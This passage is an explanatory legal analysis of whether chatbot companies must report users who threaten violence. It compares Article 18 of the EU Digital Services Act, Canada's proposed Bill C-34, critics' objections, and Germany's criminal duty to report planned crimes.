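The invented chat is a borderline case. Article 18 doesn't require a named victim or a date, so the company isn't exempt just because the chat includes neither. The company needs only a suspicion, but it must be a suspicion that a crime is "likely", and a reviewer who can't tell whether the user will act may not suspect that much. A cautious company would probably report the chat, especially if the user had also described preparations.

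Article 18 settles some questions that companies otherwise have to decide for themselves, such as which country's authorities to inform. The company informs the member state where the crime may take place, or where the suspect or the victim lives or is. If it can't tell which state that is, it can inform Europol, the EU's police agency, or the authorities where it is established, which for OpenAI is Ireland. The company must also hand over all relevant information, which would make it hard to withhold a user's messages, as Anthropic did in San Francisco. But Article 18 sets no deadline in hours, so it's unclear whether a report that took roughly 90 hours, as Anthropic's did, would count as prompt.

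Lawyers can argue either way about whether a chatbot is a hosting service. Storing a user's question may be only incidental to answering it. But ChatGPT also keeps a history that users can return to, stores the files they upload and hosts the conversations they share through public links, which looks much more like storage at their request. Some argue that a chatbot's replies are the company's own content, not the user's. That affects who is liable for a harmful answer, but it matters less for the duty to report because the threat is normally in what the user typed.

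Article 18 applies to services that host users' information, whatever their size, so a European Commission decision on ChatGPT's size would not settle whether the article covers ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the 45 million at which the Commission can designate a "very large online search engine". That designation would bring extra duties on systemic risk.

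The meaning of "becomes aware" is also unsettled. Once an employee has read a chat, as in the invented example, the company can hardly deny awareness. It is less clear whether an automated flag counts if nobody has opened it. If it does not, a company could reduce its legal exposure by hiring fewer reviewers. The Act doesn't require companies to monitor users generally, and its recitals add that it provides no legal basis for profiling them to find possible crimes.

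Outsiders can't easily tell how companies apply Article 18. The Act obliges hosting services to publish figures on government orders, complaints and content moderation, but Article 15 does not list reports made under Article 18, so a count is available only if a company volunteers one. National regulators can fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, but they would first have to find out that a company had failed to make a report.

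### What Bill C-34 requires

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and place duties on large social media and chatbot services. It would not require chatbot operators to tell the police about a dangerous user.

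Section 17 covers notifying the police, but it is addressed to the regulator. The Commission must issue guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the RCMP, what information to send and how to send it. The guidelines must cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Like Article 18, section 17 does not require a named victim or an imminent attack. Read literally, it sets an even lower bar, because suspecting a risk of a crime takes less evidence than suspecting that a crime is likely.

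An operator would apparently face no penalty just for ignoring the guidelines. Penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, apply to violations such as breaches of the Act, its regulations or the Commission's orders, according to *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the Canadian law firm Osler. But section 52 allows regulations to require further measures when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone. The government could perhaps use it to make reporting compulsory later, without returning to Parliament.

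The firmest duty is in section 51. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or seriously hurt someone else, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is available at that moment and lets them talk to a human being. That improves on listing a helpline number and carrying on, which is roughly what OpenAI and the Raine family's lawyers both describe. The rule works less well for violence, because suicide helplines are common but few services exist for someone who wants to attack a school. The company would still have to decide whether to call the police.

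Section 58 requires each operator to send the Commission a digital safety plan describing the criteria and processes, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the police. It must also give the number of notifications, the agencies it notified and the circumstances of each. A company with no threshold could comply by stating that it has none, although Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* summarises the section as requiring transparency about reporting thresholds.

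Operators must publish the plan without the circumstances of the referrals, and must leave out anything that could prejudice an investigation. The public would normally learn the criteria, the count and the names of the police forces. The bill also bars operators from giving the circumstances to researchers approved by the Commission to study their data, so only the Commission could check whether the referrals were sensible. Section 58 does not require operators to find out what the police concluded. The published plans would improve on OpenAI's quarterly count, but they would not show how precise the referrals were.

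The bill requires social media companies that remove violent content from view across Canada to preserve it for a year, but it sets no matching rule for chatbot operators that ban a violent user. It also lets employees ask the Commission to keep their identity secret when they raise concerns about their company, but only a "person in Canada" may make such a submission, so a reviewer in San Francisco who disagreed with a decision not to report a Canadian user might not qualify.

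The table compares what each law would require for the invented chat.

| Law | What triggers it | Identifiable victim needed | Must the company tell the police? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's rule for therapists | A serious threat of physical violence | Yes | No, unless a court extends the rule to AI companies and treats the pupils as identifiable |
| New York and California chatbot laws | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | No | No |
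| Article 18 of the Digital Services Act | Suspicion that a crime threatening life or safety is likely | No | Arguably, if the chatbot is a hosting service |
| Bill C-34 as introduced | Grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | No | No, but the guidelines may advise it |

### Critics of the bill

Some critics think the chatbot rules are too vague. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect depends on details still to come, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the pseudonymous blogger arcanistzed points out that operators must take "adequate" measures against harmful replies, but the bill lists factors for judging adequacy only for social media. The blogger proposes several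 for chatbots, including the risk of wrongly interrupting harmless conversations. That factor would be especially useful for the duty to interrupt, since the detectors tested so far often mistake fiction for intent.

The bill is also unclear about which companies it covers. According to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), another law firm's summary, the number of users that brings a service under the rules is not yet defined. To count as a chatbot, a system must be able to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. ChatGPT and Claude probably qualify, but a company could dispute whether a plainer assistant does.

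Other critics fear too much reporting. Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues that a system can't find every dangerous conversation without scrutinising all of them, and that users who know this will avoid sensitive subjects. Hannaford also expects that companies facing unclear duties and severe penalties will "retain more, monitor more, disclose more", and that the police may get private messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see.

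The objection about monitoring is partly right, because an operator can't interrupt a conversation about suicidal thoughts without detecting it. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* states that services would not have to monitor proactively for all harmful content, and section 12 of the bill contains a similar assurance. But section 12 concerns searches for "harmful content", a defined term that does not cover a user who merely confides suicidal thoughts. Still, a chatbot has to process every message to answer it, so an automatic interruption need not expose the user to anybody. The greater loss of privacy comes when the company stores the flag or an employee reads the chat, and section 51 requires neither.

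Hannaford also suggests that the "crisis intervention services" in section 51 might include the RCMP. This is unlikely to lead to police reports, because the section requires the chatbot to direct the user to the service but does not require it to tell the service about the user. Companies also have less incentive to over-disclose than under the CyberTipline, where they risk large fines for failing to report. That incentive would become much stronger if regulations turned the guidelines into duties.

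The guidelines' wording could greatly affect how many reports the RCMP receives and how many of them are correct. Suppose Canadians make up 2% of users in the invented example of a chatbot with a billion users. If companies reported every case that survived the first human review, because any of them might be a "risk", the police would receive about 214 reports a week, of which 14 would be correct. If companies reported only after a deeper investigation, the police would receive 17 a week, of which 13 would be correct. The lower threshold would find one more planner a week and deliver the correct reports sooner, but it would also produce nearly 200 more mistaken reports.

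The constitutional objection rests partly on *R. v. Spencer* (2014), in which the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that police need a warrant to get a subscriber's identity from an internet provider, even if the provider is willing to share it. A company that volunteers a threat is in a different position from the provider in *Spencer*, which was responding to a police request. Canada's private-sector privacy law already lets companies disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. But if a government body writes the criteria for reporting, a defence lawyer could argue that the company was acting for the state, as lawyers have argued about CyberTipline reports in the United States. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's compatibility with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lists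 the protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

### The bill's progress and the Criminal Code

The bill was still in committee in early December 2026. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) describes several days of House of Commons debate in October, after which the heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, appeared before the committee on 1 December. Four days later, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would consider amendments in the new year. The Senate must then pass the bill too.

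The rules for chatbots have received less attention than the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its definition of hate speech. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, writes that he told the committee the bill left too many issues to regulation. Miller said repeatedly that he was open to amendments, but the government has a majority and can reject any it dislikes. One simple amendment would delete "if any" from section 58, so that every chatbot operator would need written criteria for notifying the police.

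A Conservative MP quoted by Geist cited a government estimate that, once the bill passed, the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to appoint its members, pass regulations or provide guidance. If the bill became law in mid-2027, companies might have no official advice on when to call the RCMP until the second half of 2028.

British Columbia has also asked for a change to the Criminal Code, which only the federal Parliament can amend. Canadian law does not generally punish people for failing to report a planned crime, so a criminal duty to report would go much further than guidelines.

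One model is section 138 of Germany's criminal code. A person who credibly learns of a planned murder while it can still be prevented commits an offence by failing to alert the authorities or the intended victim in time. The law applies only to listed crimes, including murder. A reviewer who read the invented chat would probably not break this law by staying silent, because the user had expressed a wish but no definite plan.

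Who is subject to a criminal duty to report would matter as much as the threshold for reporting. If individual reviewers risked prison, they would probably refer almost anything alarming. If the duty fell on the company, and applied only once a trained reviewer had concluded that someone was planning an attack, the law would cover an executive who overruled the reviewer but would not punish an employee who honestly misread a chat.
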